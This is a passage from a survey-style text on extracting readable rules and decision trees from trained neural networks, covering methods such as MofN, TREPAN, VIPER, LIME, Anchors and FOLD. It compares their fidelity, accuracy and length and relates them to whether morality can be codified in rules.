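Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on two problems in molecular biology. One was recognising promoters, as in Craven's later work, using 106 stretches of DNA, half of them promoters. The other was recognising splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a sequence, using 1,000 examples. Their starting rules, taken from textbooks and the biological literature, correctly classified only 50 per cent of the promoter examples, because they rejected every example, and 61 per cent of the splice-junction examples.

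The comparison was with the researchers' own version of subset search:

| | Promoters, MofN | Promoters, subset search | Splice junctions, MofN | Splice junctions, subset search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on training examples | 99% | 87% | 93% | 86% |
| Agreement where the network was wrong | 10% | 24% | 31% | 38% |

Subset search needed 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik printed only nine MofN rules for promoters, extracted from a network with about 3,000 links. One requires any three of five specified DNA letters at fixed positions before the gene. Others still include weights, and they admit that the set is "somewhat murky".

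The fidelity figures probably overestimate fidelity on new cases, because they come from examples the networks had trained on. The second row of the table also shows that the MofN rules copied most of the network's correct answers but few of its mistakes, so in Zhou's terms they were better suited to replacing the network than to explaining it. On new examples, the promoter rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than the rules from every other method tested. For splice junctions, accuracy did not differ significantly among the MofN rules, the network and two methods that learned rules without a network.

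In earlier tests the extracted rules had outperformed their networks on both problems. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, thought that the networks had learned accidental quirks of their training examples and that extraction had removed them. There is some support for this explanation, since changing the training to reduce this effect improved the networks, hardly affected the rules, and closed the gap between them. So extraction can sometimes lose fidelity by removing noise that the network had learned.

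MofN may also have done well because its rule format suits promoters. A promoter works if enough bonds form between the DNA and a protein, and it may not matter much which ones. Towell and Shavlik suggest that each problem may have a "natural" language in which its solution is shortest. If morality has such a language, a method that uses a different one could return a long and unfaithful list of rules even though a short moral code exists. An M-of-N rule, for instance, gives all its conditions the same importance, which few moral philosophers would accept for lying and killing.

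MofN's main limitation is that it needs a network that began as a set of rules, and networks with random initial weights violate its assumptions. Alexander and Mozer avoided the slow search another way, by working out what pattern of weights each kind of logical expression would produce and finding the pattern closest to a unit's actual weights. For plain "and" and "or" expressions, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

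### Ranges instead of switches

Many networks spread information over units that are neither fully on nor fully off. In 1995 Thrun proposed *validity-interval analysis* for such networks and tested it on a robot arm problem. The method assigns each unit a range of possible values and works out how the ranges in one layer limit the ranges in the next.

To test a rule, the method assumes that the rule's conditions hold and its conclusion is false, then looks for a contradiction. In the unit for wrong acts, if harm, a lie and a broken promise are all present and the fourth feature has any value from 0 to 1, the weighted sum is between 9 and 12. If the act were not wrong, the sum would be at most 8, which is a contradiction, so the rule holds without exception. A rule that requires only harm and a lie fails, because the sum could then be anywhere between 6 and 12.

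With several layers, the ranges can be too wide. Suppose one unit outputs x and another outputs 1 − x, where x is between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but tracking each unit's range separately shows only that the sum is between 0 and 2. The analysis may therefore fail to confirm a true rule, but it never confirms a false one.

### The limits of exact extraction

Researchers usually cite Golea's *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996) for the result that finding the smallest set of rules equivalent to a trained network is NP-hard, so no known method can do it for every network in a reasonable time as networks get larger.

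Even checking a rule is hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a given rule holds for a *ReLU network* is co-NP-complete. In such a network, each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. A single counterexample refutes a rule, but every known method that can always confirm a true one takes exponential time in the worst case.

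Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 if and only if some assignment of "true" and "false" to the formula's variables makes it true. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when no assignment works, so checking the rule means solving a standard hard problem. Finding the smallest rule set is hard for the same reason. If no assignment works, the smallest set of rules for when the output reaches 1 is empty, so a method that always found the smallest set would also solve the standard problem.

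These results are about the worst case, and a particular network may be easy to analyse. They still matter when extraction from a large network fails, because short rules might exist that no practical search would find.

Another of Wurm's theorems concerns exact numerical outputs, so it is less relevant to uncodifiability than it looks. If a finite set of rules of the usual kinds is consistent and determines a ReLU network's output for every input, the network must give the same output everywhere. Rules of these kinds can limit the output to a range in each region, but wherever the output changes with the input, one can alter it slightly without breaking any rule. A network that only has to answer "wrong" or "permissible" can have a complete finite set of rules even if its answers vary.

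Any ReLU network can be written as a set of rules, in the form of a decision tree, that gives the same output for every input. Suppose a network classifies how two people divide some money, with shares x and y, as fair or unfair. One unit computes x − y, or zero if that is negative, and another computes y − x in the same way. The network classifies the division as unfair if the two outputs add up to more than 1. The equivalent tree first checks whether x is larger than y. If so, it classifies the division as unfair when x − y is more than 1, and if not, when y − x is more than 1.

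The general method is to ask whether each unit's weighted sum is positive. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs, and a final question about that sum gives the verdict. The resulting tree can be very large, because fifty units have 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, more than a thousand trillion, and each may need its own branch. Some patterns are impossible, as in the example, where the two units are never on together. With only two inputs, a single layer of fifty units has at most 1,276 patterns that cover more than a boundary line. But the number can grow very quickly as inputs and layers are added, and most of the tree's questions are about weighted sums of many features. The tree has a fidelity of 100 per cent and is a clear case of opaque codification.

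### Rules from deeper networks

Recent weight-based methods usually give up exactness to handle more layers. In *xDNN(ASP)*, Trieu and Son (2026) work backwards from the output. They first use a standard rule-learning program to find rules that predict each training example's recorded answer from the values of the network's last hidden layer. They then learn rules that predict each condition in those rules, such as "this unit's value is at most −0.372", from the layer before, and repeat this until they reach the inputs. The result is an answer-set program, a set of logical rules that can also draw conclusions from the absence of evidence.

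They illustrate this with a small network that answers 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The extracted program answers 0 if a unit in the second hidden layer has a value of −0.372 or less, and 1 otherwise. The value is that low when a unit in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746. The first condition holds when both inputs are 0, and the second when both are 1. So the answer is 0 if the inputs match and 1 if they differ. Changing an input from 0 to 1 raises the answer when the other input is 0 and lowers it when the other is 1. Holists say reasons can vary in this way, but the network's rule can still be stated in one sentence.

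Trieu and Son then trained larger networks on 1,000 artificial examples with ten features, of which only two affected the answer. Their best program was 94 per cent accurate, compared with 96.3 per cent for its network. When three features affected the answer, the figures were 83.4 and 91.9 per cent. A decision tree trained directly on the three-feature data was only 52.3 per cent accurate, so training a network first helped.

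These figures compare the two accuracies, which is what Trieu and Son mean by fidelity. They do not give fidelity as defined above, because a program and a network can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. But the accuracies do limit how often the two could have agreed. There were only two possible answers, so the program and the network disagreed whenever exactly one of them was wrong. In the easier task they were wrong on 6 and 3.7 per cent of cases, so they agreed on between 90.3 and 97.7 per cent. In the harder task they agreed on between 75.3 and 91.5 per cent.

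The program also grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son acknowledge that it may be difficult to read directly. They found it more useful for identifying which units mattered. In the harder task, most units had little influence on the rules, and a new network with 10 hidden units instead of 128 was about as accurate.

### Networks that are already formulas

Instead of approximating a finished network, a researcher can train one whose units are logical operations from the start. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

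not x = 1 − x,
x and y = max(0, x + y − 1),
x or y = min(1, x + y).

A unit can output its weighted sum plus a constant b, cut off at 0 and 1. If it has two inputs, x and y, with weights of 1, and b is −1, it computes x + y − 1, cut off at 0, which is "x and y". If b is 0, it computes "x or y". Changing an input's weight to −1 and adjusting b to match negates that input. When every unit has one of these forms, anyone can read the network's formula from its weights with no loss of fidelity.

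The difficulty is training the network so that its weights end up as −1, 0 or 1. Leandro compared three training methods on six datasets, with ten runs of each. Two methods always produced whole-number weights, but usually left units that were neither an "and" nor an "or", so the formula was again an approximation. The third gave exact formulas when it worked, but on a breast cancer dataset it never reached whole-number weights. No method averaged above 71.4 per cent accuracy on any dataset.

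Leandro's best results come from individual runs. One produced a formula for heart disease that used only five of 22 features. The formula classifies a patient as ill unless one of two groups of reassuring signs is present, such as normal blood pressure, no blocked vessels and a normal exercise reading. It was correct for 85 per cent of 61 new patients. But the ten reported runs of the same training method were all 60 per cent accurate, so this formula must come from another run.

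The other notable result is for MONK-3, an artificial puzzle in which a program learns to classify imaginary figures by features such as body shape and jacket colour. One run ended with the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which presumably means that the figure has neither an octagonal body nor a blue jacket. It was correct for 97.2 per cent of the 432 possible figures. The puzzle's definition also admits any figure with a green jacket and a sword, and the formula's only errors were 12 such figures that it wrongly excluded. The formula was an exact reading of its network, so the network had not learned this second condition. Leandro attributes the errors to noise that the puzzle's designers added to the data, but they added it only to the training examples.

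## Learning trees and programs by querying the network

Query-based extraction uses a network only as an *oracle* that classifies any case a researcher makes up, so it works on any kind of network. It learns a tree, a program or a list of rules from the answers. The same methods would work on any other source of verdicts, including a person willing to classify enough cases.

### TREPAN

TREPAN, the method behind Craven's promoter trees, grows a decision tree one question at a time. Craven and Shavlik (1995) designed it, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, to avoid the shortage of examples that limits ordinary tree learning. In one of their datasets, which had 303 heart patients, four successive even splits would leave about 19 patients in each group, too few to choose a fifth question well. TREPAN can always get more examples by querying the network about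 more cases.

It works as a loop:

1. The network classifies all the training examples, and the tree starts as a single leaf.
2. The algorithm picks the leaf where another question could raise fidelity most. A leaf's score is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that end up there. A leaf with 40 per cent of the cases and a fidelity of 95 per cent scores 0.02. One with 10 per cent of the cases and a fidelity of 70 per cent scores 0.03, so it goes first.
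3. The algorithm gathers at least 1,000 cases that reach this leaf. If the training examples run out, it invents more. It draws each feature's value at random, following how common the values are in the training data, and keeps only to the answers that lead to this leaf.
4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N question. It adds one condition at a time, and either keeps M the same or raises it by one.
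5. Each answer to the question leads to a new leaf. If further queries make the algorithm 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the cases at a leaf get the same answer from the network, it leaves that leaf alone.
6. It returns to step 2, and stops when no leaf needs another question or the tree has 15 questions.

Each pass through the loop gives one point on a fidelity–complexity curve. TREPAN never revises an earlier question, so a better tree of the same size may exist.

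Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the data. The four tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, and predicting US Congress members' party from their votes. All figures come from cases held out of training.

| | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions, C4.5 | Questions, TREPAN |
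|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters. They also had fewer questions than C4.5's trees. But when length is measured by the number of features, the promoter trees were about twice as long as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), and only the protein-coding trees were much shorter (36 against 155).

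Because each task has only two possible answers, these figures also let us work out how many of its network's mistakes each tree reproduced. On the voting task, the network was wrong on 7.8 per cent of cases, the tree was wrong on 9.2 per cent, and they disagreed on 4.1 per cent. Both were therefore wrong on about 6.5 per cent, so the tree reproduced more than four-fifths of the network's mistakes. On the promoter task, the tree reproduced only about two-fifths. By Zhou's standard, the voting tree explains its network much better than the promoter tree does, even though both trees are nearly as accurate as their networks.

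TREPAN's invented cases are a weak point because it draws each feature separately and so can combine values that never occur together. If the features described acts and the people who perform them, it might query the network about an infant who breaks a contract. The network would output some verdict, and TREPAN would try to fit the tree to it.

A method restricted to queries may also miss a short tree that exists, because learning a decision tree from queries is computationally hard in general. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that converts networks into trees in polynomial time, but it relies on the network's internal structure as well as its answers.

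### Born-again and soft trees

Breiman and Shang used a similar idea in 1996 for their *born-again trees*. A group of trees that vote on each case is usually more accurate than one tree, but hard to read. Breiman and Shang trained a single tree to reproduce the group's answers.

Frosst and Hinton's *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) changed the tree itself so that it could learn more from a network. At each question, a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through a curve to get the probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree answers from the leaf the case is most likely to reach. Small changes in the weights make small changes in the result, so the researchers could train the whole tree at once, as they would a network.

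Frosst and Hinton trained a soft tree of depth 8 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the correct labels alone, the tree reached an accuracy of at most 94.45 per cent, compared with 99.21 per cent for a network. It reached 96.76 per cent when they trained it on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions. The predictions are more informative than the labels because a network might, for example, give an untidy 3 some probability of being an 8. The same technique raised accuracy in predicting the outcome of Connect Four games from 78.63 to 80.60 per cent. On a set of capital letters, it raised accuracy from 78 to 81 per cent, still far below the 95.9 per cent of the networks the tree was imitating.

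A tree of this depth has 255 questions, but classifying one digit takes only eight. Each question is a weighted sum over every pixel, and its weights can be displayed as an image. One question separates 3s from 8s based on whether there is ink in the two places where the open ends of a 3 would close. A reader can understand the weights because they form a picture. A weighted sum over thirty features of an act would instead give the reader thirty numbers to think about at each step.

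*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines learning from a network's outputs with weight-based extraction. It trains a small network to imitate a large one, then derives rules from the shapes of the small network's activation curves. The aim was to run the model on cheap hardware, and the rules lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

### Imitating a policy

One mistake by a policy can lead to others, because its actions affect which situations come next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that this dependence violates the usual statistical assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution.

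Suppose a tree imitates a network that drives a car, and the tree errs on 1 per cent of steps. One error can take the car towards the verge, where the network never drove, so the tree has no training cases there and may err again. If the tree always recovers at once, it makes on average one wrong step in a drive of 100 steps and two in a drive of 200. If the first error makes every later step wrong, the averages are about 37 and 114.

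Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The researcher lets the surrogate act, records the situations it gets into, and looks up what the network would have done in each. The researcher then adds these cases to the training data and retrains the surrogate.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also takes account of how much each mistake costs. Many policy networks come with a *Q-function*, an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each situation. For every situation s, VIPER calculates

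V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expected reward if the network stays in control and the second term is the expected reward after the worst available action a. The difference is small if nothing the player does matters much, and large if one wrong move loses the game. VIPER then samples its training cases in proportion to this difference, so that the tree learns most from the situations where a mistake would be expensive. It repeats the process many times and keeps the best tree.

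In the video game Pong, VIPER extracted a tree with 769 nodes, counting questions and leaves, that achieved the perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. A tree with a single question was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. Controlling a simulated running robot was much harder, and a tree of 9,757 nodes earned about 96 per cent of the network's reward.

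A tree with a perfect test score could still make mistakes. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER's tree of 31 nodes never lost in testing. Bastani and colleagues then used a program that checks logical formulas to look for a losing game, and found one in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and may miss it. They added one question to the top of the tree and proved that the corrected version never loses. Correcting the network or proving anything about it would have been much harder.

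A surrogate can have high fidelity at each step and earn no reward, or have low fidelity and earn almost as much as the network. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an artificial example, which we can picture as a corridor. The player starts in the middle, 99 steps from either end. One step before the left end is a side door with a prize of 300, and at the right end is a prize of slightly less than 300. The network walks left and takes the door. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the network on 99 of its 100 moves, but misses the door and gets nothing. A surrogate that always goes right agrees with the network on one move in 100 and gets almost the full prize. This second surrogate could replace the network with little loss of reward, but it is a very poor explanation of what the network does.

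Imitation can also waste the few questions a small tree has. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared VIPER with a method that searches directly for the tree of a given size that earns the most reward. The trees had at most seven questions, and both methods had up to two hours for each of 13 small tasks. To make the comparison fair, VIPER imitated an exact solution of each task instead of a network. The direct method did at least as well on 11 tasks and came close to the best possible reward on eight of them.

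One task was to cross a frozen lake, a 12-by-12 grid with holes in it, where the player sometimes slips sideways. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 1, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the direct method's scored 0.68. The solution that VIPER imitated often visited the right side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its queries there. But a player following VIPER's simple tree never reached that side and fell into holes on the left that the direct method avoided. VIPER did better at tic-tac-toe, which was too large for the direct search to finish in time.

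Vos and Verwer also built trees that exactly copied the best policies. For steering a robot through a three-dimensional grid, the exact copy needed 68 questions, but a different tree with seven questions earned just as much reward. Similarly, a short ethical code might have low fidelity to a wise person's verdicts while another short code gives equally good ones. We can compare the robot's policies by their reward, but people disagree about what would play that role in ethics.

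Large VIPER trees are opaque too. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules that lead to an action, but that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

### Programs and formulas

A surrogate can also be a short program or a formula. Early methods for learning programs by imitating policies often performed poorly. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2018 that networks outperformed one such method even at balancing the pole.

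Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They extracted about 40,000 surrogates from networks that controlled simple machines and simulated robots or played Atari games. The surrogates were ordinary trees, single-layer formulas, very small networks, and trees whose questions use weighted sums. The researchers translated them into plain Python programs without loops or shortcuts, so that every arithmetic step was visible.

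One of these programs controls a car that is too weak to drive straight out of a valley. It computes three weighted sums of the car's position p and velocity v:

- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

The program takes whichever action has the largest sum. Near the bottom of the valley, p is about −0.5. If the car is rolling left with a velocity of −0.02, the sums are about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. If it is rolling right at 0.02, they are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. At moderate speeds, the program therefore mostly pushes the way the car is already rolling, which builds up enough speed to escape. A reader has to work through some examples before they can put this rule into words.

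Kohler and colleagues estimated readability without human readers. They used a program's run time to estimate how hard it would be to follow for one decision, and its length to estimate how hard it would be to read in full. The two measures sometimes gave conflicting results. A tree uses only one path for each decision, so it runs quickly, but the whole tree can be longer than a small network with a similar number of parameters. A moral code might likewise be easy to apply to any single case but too long for anyone to understand as a whole.

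No type of surrogate was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of reward and simplicity for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. In the spacecraft task, surrogates could be made simpler up to a point without doing worse. None of the surrogates reached the score that counted as solving Seaquest, a submarine game where 180 numbers describe each situation, compared with 20 in Pong. The number of these inputs was also the best predictor of how long the good surrogates took to run. The researchers tried only a few formats and sizes, so Seaquest may still have a readable solution.

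### Rules that hold near one case

*Local surrogates* explain one decision at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published the best-known method, LIME, in 2016. It makes many altered copies of a case, queries the network about each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the answers, with the closest copies counting most. The feature weights indicate which features mattered for that decision.

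The lying network from earlier shows why such explanations are hard to combine. It condemns a lie outside a game unless the lie saves a life and breaks no promise. If a lie outside a game saves no life and breaks no promise, the network condemns it, but would permit it if it were part of a game or saved a life. Adding a promise would change nothing, so a local explanation would give promises little or no weight. The network also condemns a lie outside a game that saves a life but breaks a promise. In that case, removing the promise would change the verdict, while whether the lie saves a life makes no difference.

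Each LIME explanation is correct for cases close to the one it explains. To use two explanations together, a reader would have to know where one stops applying and the other starts, and LIME does not provide this. Frosst and Hinton similarly object that the method needs a new model for every region of interest. The explanations can also be unstable, since a different sample of altered copies may produce different weights for the same case.

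The same three researchers later developed Anchors, which shows where each explanation applies. An *anchor* is a rule whose conditions almost guarantee the network's answer, whatever the other features are. The user sets the required reliability, for example 95 per cent. "A lie outside a game that breaks a promise is wrong" is a perfectly reliable anchor for the lying network and covers two of the 16 possible cases.

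Five perfectly reliable anchors cover all 16 cases for this small network, so together they can serve as a code. With more features, the number needed may become enormous. And if anchors are only 95 per cent reliable, two of them can imply opposite verdicts on a case that both cover, with no way to decide which should prevail. So each of a network's verdicts can have a convincing rule even if there is no usable code for all of them. Similarly, a person could cite a principle for every judgment she makes and still have no usable code.

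### Evolved rules and invented cases

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, argue that a doctor needs rules that stay the same for all patients, which local explanations cannot supply. Their method, also called NeuroRule, evolves such rules. It begins with 100 sets of if-then rules and scores each set by how often it agrees with the network. It then recombines and randomly alters the better sets, and continues for 200 generations. When several rules apply to a case, each adds its weight to its answer, and a default rule covers cases that no other rule matches.

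The researchers tested NeuroRule on networks that diagnosed breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained each network on patients whose measurements were all near the middle of the range, and kept patients with extreme measurements for a separate test. Using three different cut-offs for each disease gave nine comparisons. NeuroRule's rules were more accurate than rules evolved directly from the medical records in seven of the nine, when tested on new patients with mid-range measurements.

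NeuroRule also produced very short rule sets when the researchers rewarded brevity as well as agreement with the network. In one breast cancer test, the average number of conditions fell from 38.6 to 1.5, while accuracy stayed at 94.7 per cent. Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy instead of fidelity, but the two are equal here because the network was right about every ordinary patient. One or two conditions therefore reproduced almost all of the network's behaviour on these patients.

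On the extreme patients, the rules were more accurate than the network in seven of the nine comparisons. The largest gap was in the same breast cancer test, where the longer rule sets reached 90.9 per cent and the network 75.9 per cent. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the rules had captured general principles and the network had not. That may be so, but the rules could be more accurate only by departing from the network, and they must have disagreed with it on at least 15 per cent of the extreme patients in that test.

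In the last experiment, the researchers assumed that the original patient records were no longer available. They generated random patients by choosing each measurement anywhere between its lowest and highest recorded values, and used the network's answers to evolve the rules. On ordinary real patients, the new rules were less accurate than the earlier ones in all nine comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points and 3.8 on average. They were also less accurate in every comparison than rules evolved directly from the records, so learning from the network no longer had an advantage. In the breast cancer test where accuracy equals fidelity, both fell from 94.7 to 92.7 per cent.

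Kodavanti and colleagues call this a slight reduction and regard the result as proof that the method is feasible without the original data. They attribute the loss to rules that used some of their conditions to copy the network's unreliable answers in regions where it had little or no training data. If so, part of the loss comes from imitating the network too closely in those regions. TREPAN partly avoids this problem by keeping the real examples and generating new ones according to how common each value is, though it too can invent impossible combinations.

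## Rules with exceptions

People usually state a moral rule first and its exceptions afterwards, and an extraction method can use the same format. A *default rule*, also called a defeasible rule, gives its conclusion unless an exception applies, and an exception can have exceptions of its own. The lying network from earlier then becomes:

- A lie is wrong, unless an exception applies.
- It is an exception if the lie is part of a game.
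- It is an exception if the lie saves a life, unless the speaker promised to tell the truth.

This takes four conditions, while the earlier flat rules that each end in "wrong" take six. But flat rules also take only four if they describe permissible acts instead. An act is permissible if it includes no lie, if it is part of a game, or if it saves a life and breaks no promise. In a case this small, the saving therefore depends on which verdict the flat rules describe.

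Deeper nesting makes both sets of flat rules long. Suppose lying has five exceptions, each of these has five exceptions of its own, and one further fact cancels each of those 25. The default version has 1 + 5 + 25 + 25 = 56 conditions. Each flat rule for "wrong" covers one combination of ways the five main exceptions can fail to apply. Each exception can fail in six ways, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 rules. There are 161 flat rules for "permissible". *FOLD-RM* (2022) notes that writing out nested exceptions in full also makes learned programs much longer. All versions give the same verdicts, so exceptions let the fidelity–complexity curve rise sooner without raising its highest point.

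### Decision lists and ripple-down rules

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, expressed exceptions through the order of the rules. A decision list is a series of if-then rules, and the reader uses the first one that applies. For the lying network:

1. If the act includes no lie, it is permissible.
2. If it is part of a game, it is permissible.
3. If the speaker promised to tell the truth, it is wrong.
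4. If it saves a life, it is permissible.
5. Otherwise it is wrong.

In the simplest decision lists, each rule tests at most one feature. Rivest proved that lists whose rules have at most k conditions can express everything that decision trees of depth k can, and more. His simple algorithm for learning such a list looks for any rule of the permitted length where the examples it matches all have the same verdict, adds it to the list, removes those examples and repeats. For a fixed k, the algorithm is fast and always finds a list that fits the examples if one exists.

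A rule in the list can be misleading on its own. The fourth rule seems to permit any lie that saves a life, but it applies only when the speaker made no promise. To use the fortieth rule in a list, a reader must first check that none of the previous 39 applies.

Ripple-down rules keep each exception next to the rule it corrects. Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney developed them in the late 1980s, while maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests. When the program got a case wrong, an expert added a correction that applied only where the faulty rule had given its answer, so it could not change verdicts elsewhere. To write the correction, the expert named a feature that distinguished the new case from the case that had prompted the old rule.

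A person could build a moral code this way. She starts with "lying is wrong", thinks of a bluff at poker, and adds an exception for games. She adds another for lies that save a life, and then an exception to that one for lies that break a promise. Each of McDowell's counterexamples would then call for another exception, and the dispute would be about whether the exceptions ever end. The method also requires that she can always name the distinguishing feature, so McDowell's person who can only say "But don't you see?" could not add the next rule.

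### How the FOLD algorithms learn exceptions

The FOLD algorithms, from Gopal Gupta's group at the University of Texas at Dallas, learn default rules automatically. Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, describe a version that would handle the 16 possible cases of the lying example as follows:

1. It starts with "every act is wrong" and adds the condition that best separates the wrong acts from the permissible ones. "It includes a lie" and "it is not part of a game" do equally well. If it picks the lie, three wrong acts and five permissible ones remain.
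2. It adds "it is not part of a game", which leaves three wrong acts and one permissible one.
3. The permissible acts now number no more than half the wrong ones, so it stops adding conditions and looks for exceptions. It swaps the two groups, so that the permissible lie is now the case to capture and the three wrong lies are the cases to avoid.
4. It finds that the permissible lie saves a life and breaks no promise, and makes this the exception.

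The result is the four-condition rule from the earlier example. With more cases, the algorithm can swap the groups again, which gives exceptions to exceptions. The threshold greatly affects the length of the rule set. On census records, the algorithm produced 13 rules with the threshold at one half, but hundreds when it had to remove every wrongly covered case before looking for exceptions.

The algorithm also has to decide what counts as an exception. According to *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017), which introduced FOLD, exceptions may have a pattern that the available features can describe, while noise has none. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (2018) adds that neither the default nor its exceptions cover outlying cases. Leaving them out is sensible for medical records with typing errors. In ethics, a verdict that looks like noise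 might be a mistake or a good judgment about something that no feature records, and the algorithm would treat both the same way.

### Rule counts and accuracy

The task on the census records was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. FOLD-R++ was 86 per cent accurate with 13 rules, while RIPPER, a widely used learner of flat rules, was 61 per cent accurate with 53 rules. But RIPPER's result is a weak baseline, because the reported error rates imply that about three-quarters of the people earned $50,000 or less, and predicting this for everyone would have been more accurate.

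Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, compared three learners on 19 datasets. The averages were:

| | Rules | Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 23.6 | 82.8 | 81% |
| FOLD-R++ | 18.1 | 40.4 | 88% |
| FOLD-SE | 4.2 | 9.2 | 88% |

The rules came directly from the data, so the table shows accuracy and not fidelity to a network.

Exceptions explain less of the difference in rule counts in this table than they seem to. RIPPER had fewer rules than FOLD-R++ on 10 of the 19 datasets. Its average rule count is high mainly because it produced 180 rules on one large set of Australian weather records. Without that dataset, RIPPER averaged 14.9 rules and FOLD-R++ 16.4, although FOLD-R++ still used fewer conditions.

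FOLD-SE produces much shorter rule lists than FOLD-R++ in the same format because it chooses conditions by a different formula and drops any rule that covers fewer than 0.5 per cent of the training examples. The new formula alone cut FOLD-R++'s average from 17.5 to 8.3 rules on 18 datasets. *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification* (2025) also found that FOLD-SE produced far fewer rules with almost the same average accuracy.

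Exceptions sometimes contribute very little. In Wang and Gupta's own example, a FOLD-R++ program for the census records had nine rules, six of them for exceptions. On about 6,500 test cases, the two main rules covered 5,427 people and the other seven covered three. FOLD-SE reduced the program to two rules, and accuracy stayed at 84 per cent. On a dataset of brain recordings, however, cutting the number of rules from 69.1 to 5.1 lowered accuracy from 72 to 67 per cent. Dropping rare exceptions may have little effect on an average score, but a moral code that ignored every rare exception might fail in the cases people care about most.

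A program with fewer rules may not be easier to read. FOLD programs give each set of exceptions an invented name, such as "ab1", and define it on separate lines. Separate definitions of this kind slowed readers in the experiment by Lage and colleagues.

### Default rules from image networks

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, in *NeSyFOLD*, used the same learners to extract rules from image classifiers. The early layers of these classifiers consist of *filters*, small pattern detectors that respond to parts of a picture. The method records how strongly each filter in the last of these layers responds to each training image, and converts the responses to "on" or "off". A FOLD algorithm then learns default rules from these values, and the rules replace all the later layers. The result is an answer-set program, like the programs that Trieu and Son extracted.

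Another step names the filters. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a rule that classifies a picture as a bedroom if the network detects a bed and a pillow but no sink. The program can also list the rules it used to reach each answer. The filters remain a network, so the rules explain only the last part of the computation.

Converting the filters' responses to "on" or "off" discards information. *ERIC* (2020), an earlier system that extracted rules from image networks with decision trees, lost about 15 per cent in accuracy. Deeper trees improved both accuracy and fidelity but made the program longer. The review reports that a special training method often shortens NeSyFOLD's rule sets by more than 60 per cent with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic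 Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, trained networks whose filters were already close to "on" or "off". The resulting rule sets were 53 per cent smaller on average, and the gap in accuracy between rules and network narrowed to 3 per cent. Both improvements came from changing the network to suit the rules, which someone studying the moral judgments people already make cannot do.

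### Moral principles with exceptions

Several philosophers have proposed moral principles of a similar form. Richard Holton suggests that moral principles contain an unspoken clause, "that's it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes "lying is wrong" to mean that if an act is a lie, and that's it, the act is wrong. The clause is true when no other moral principle supersedes this one, given the facts. A lie that saves a life might then be permissible because a principle about saving lives supersedes the one about lying.

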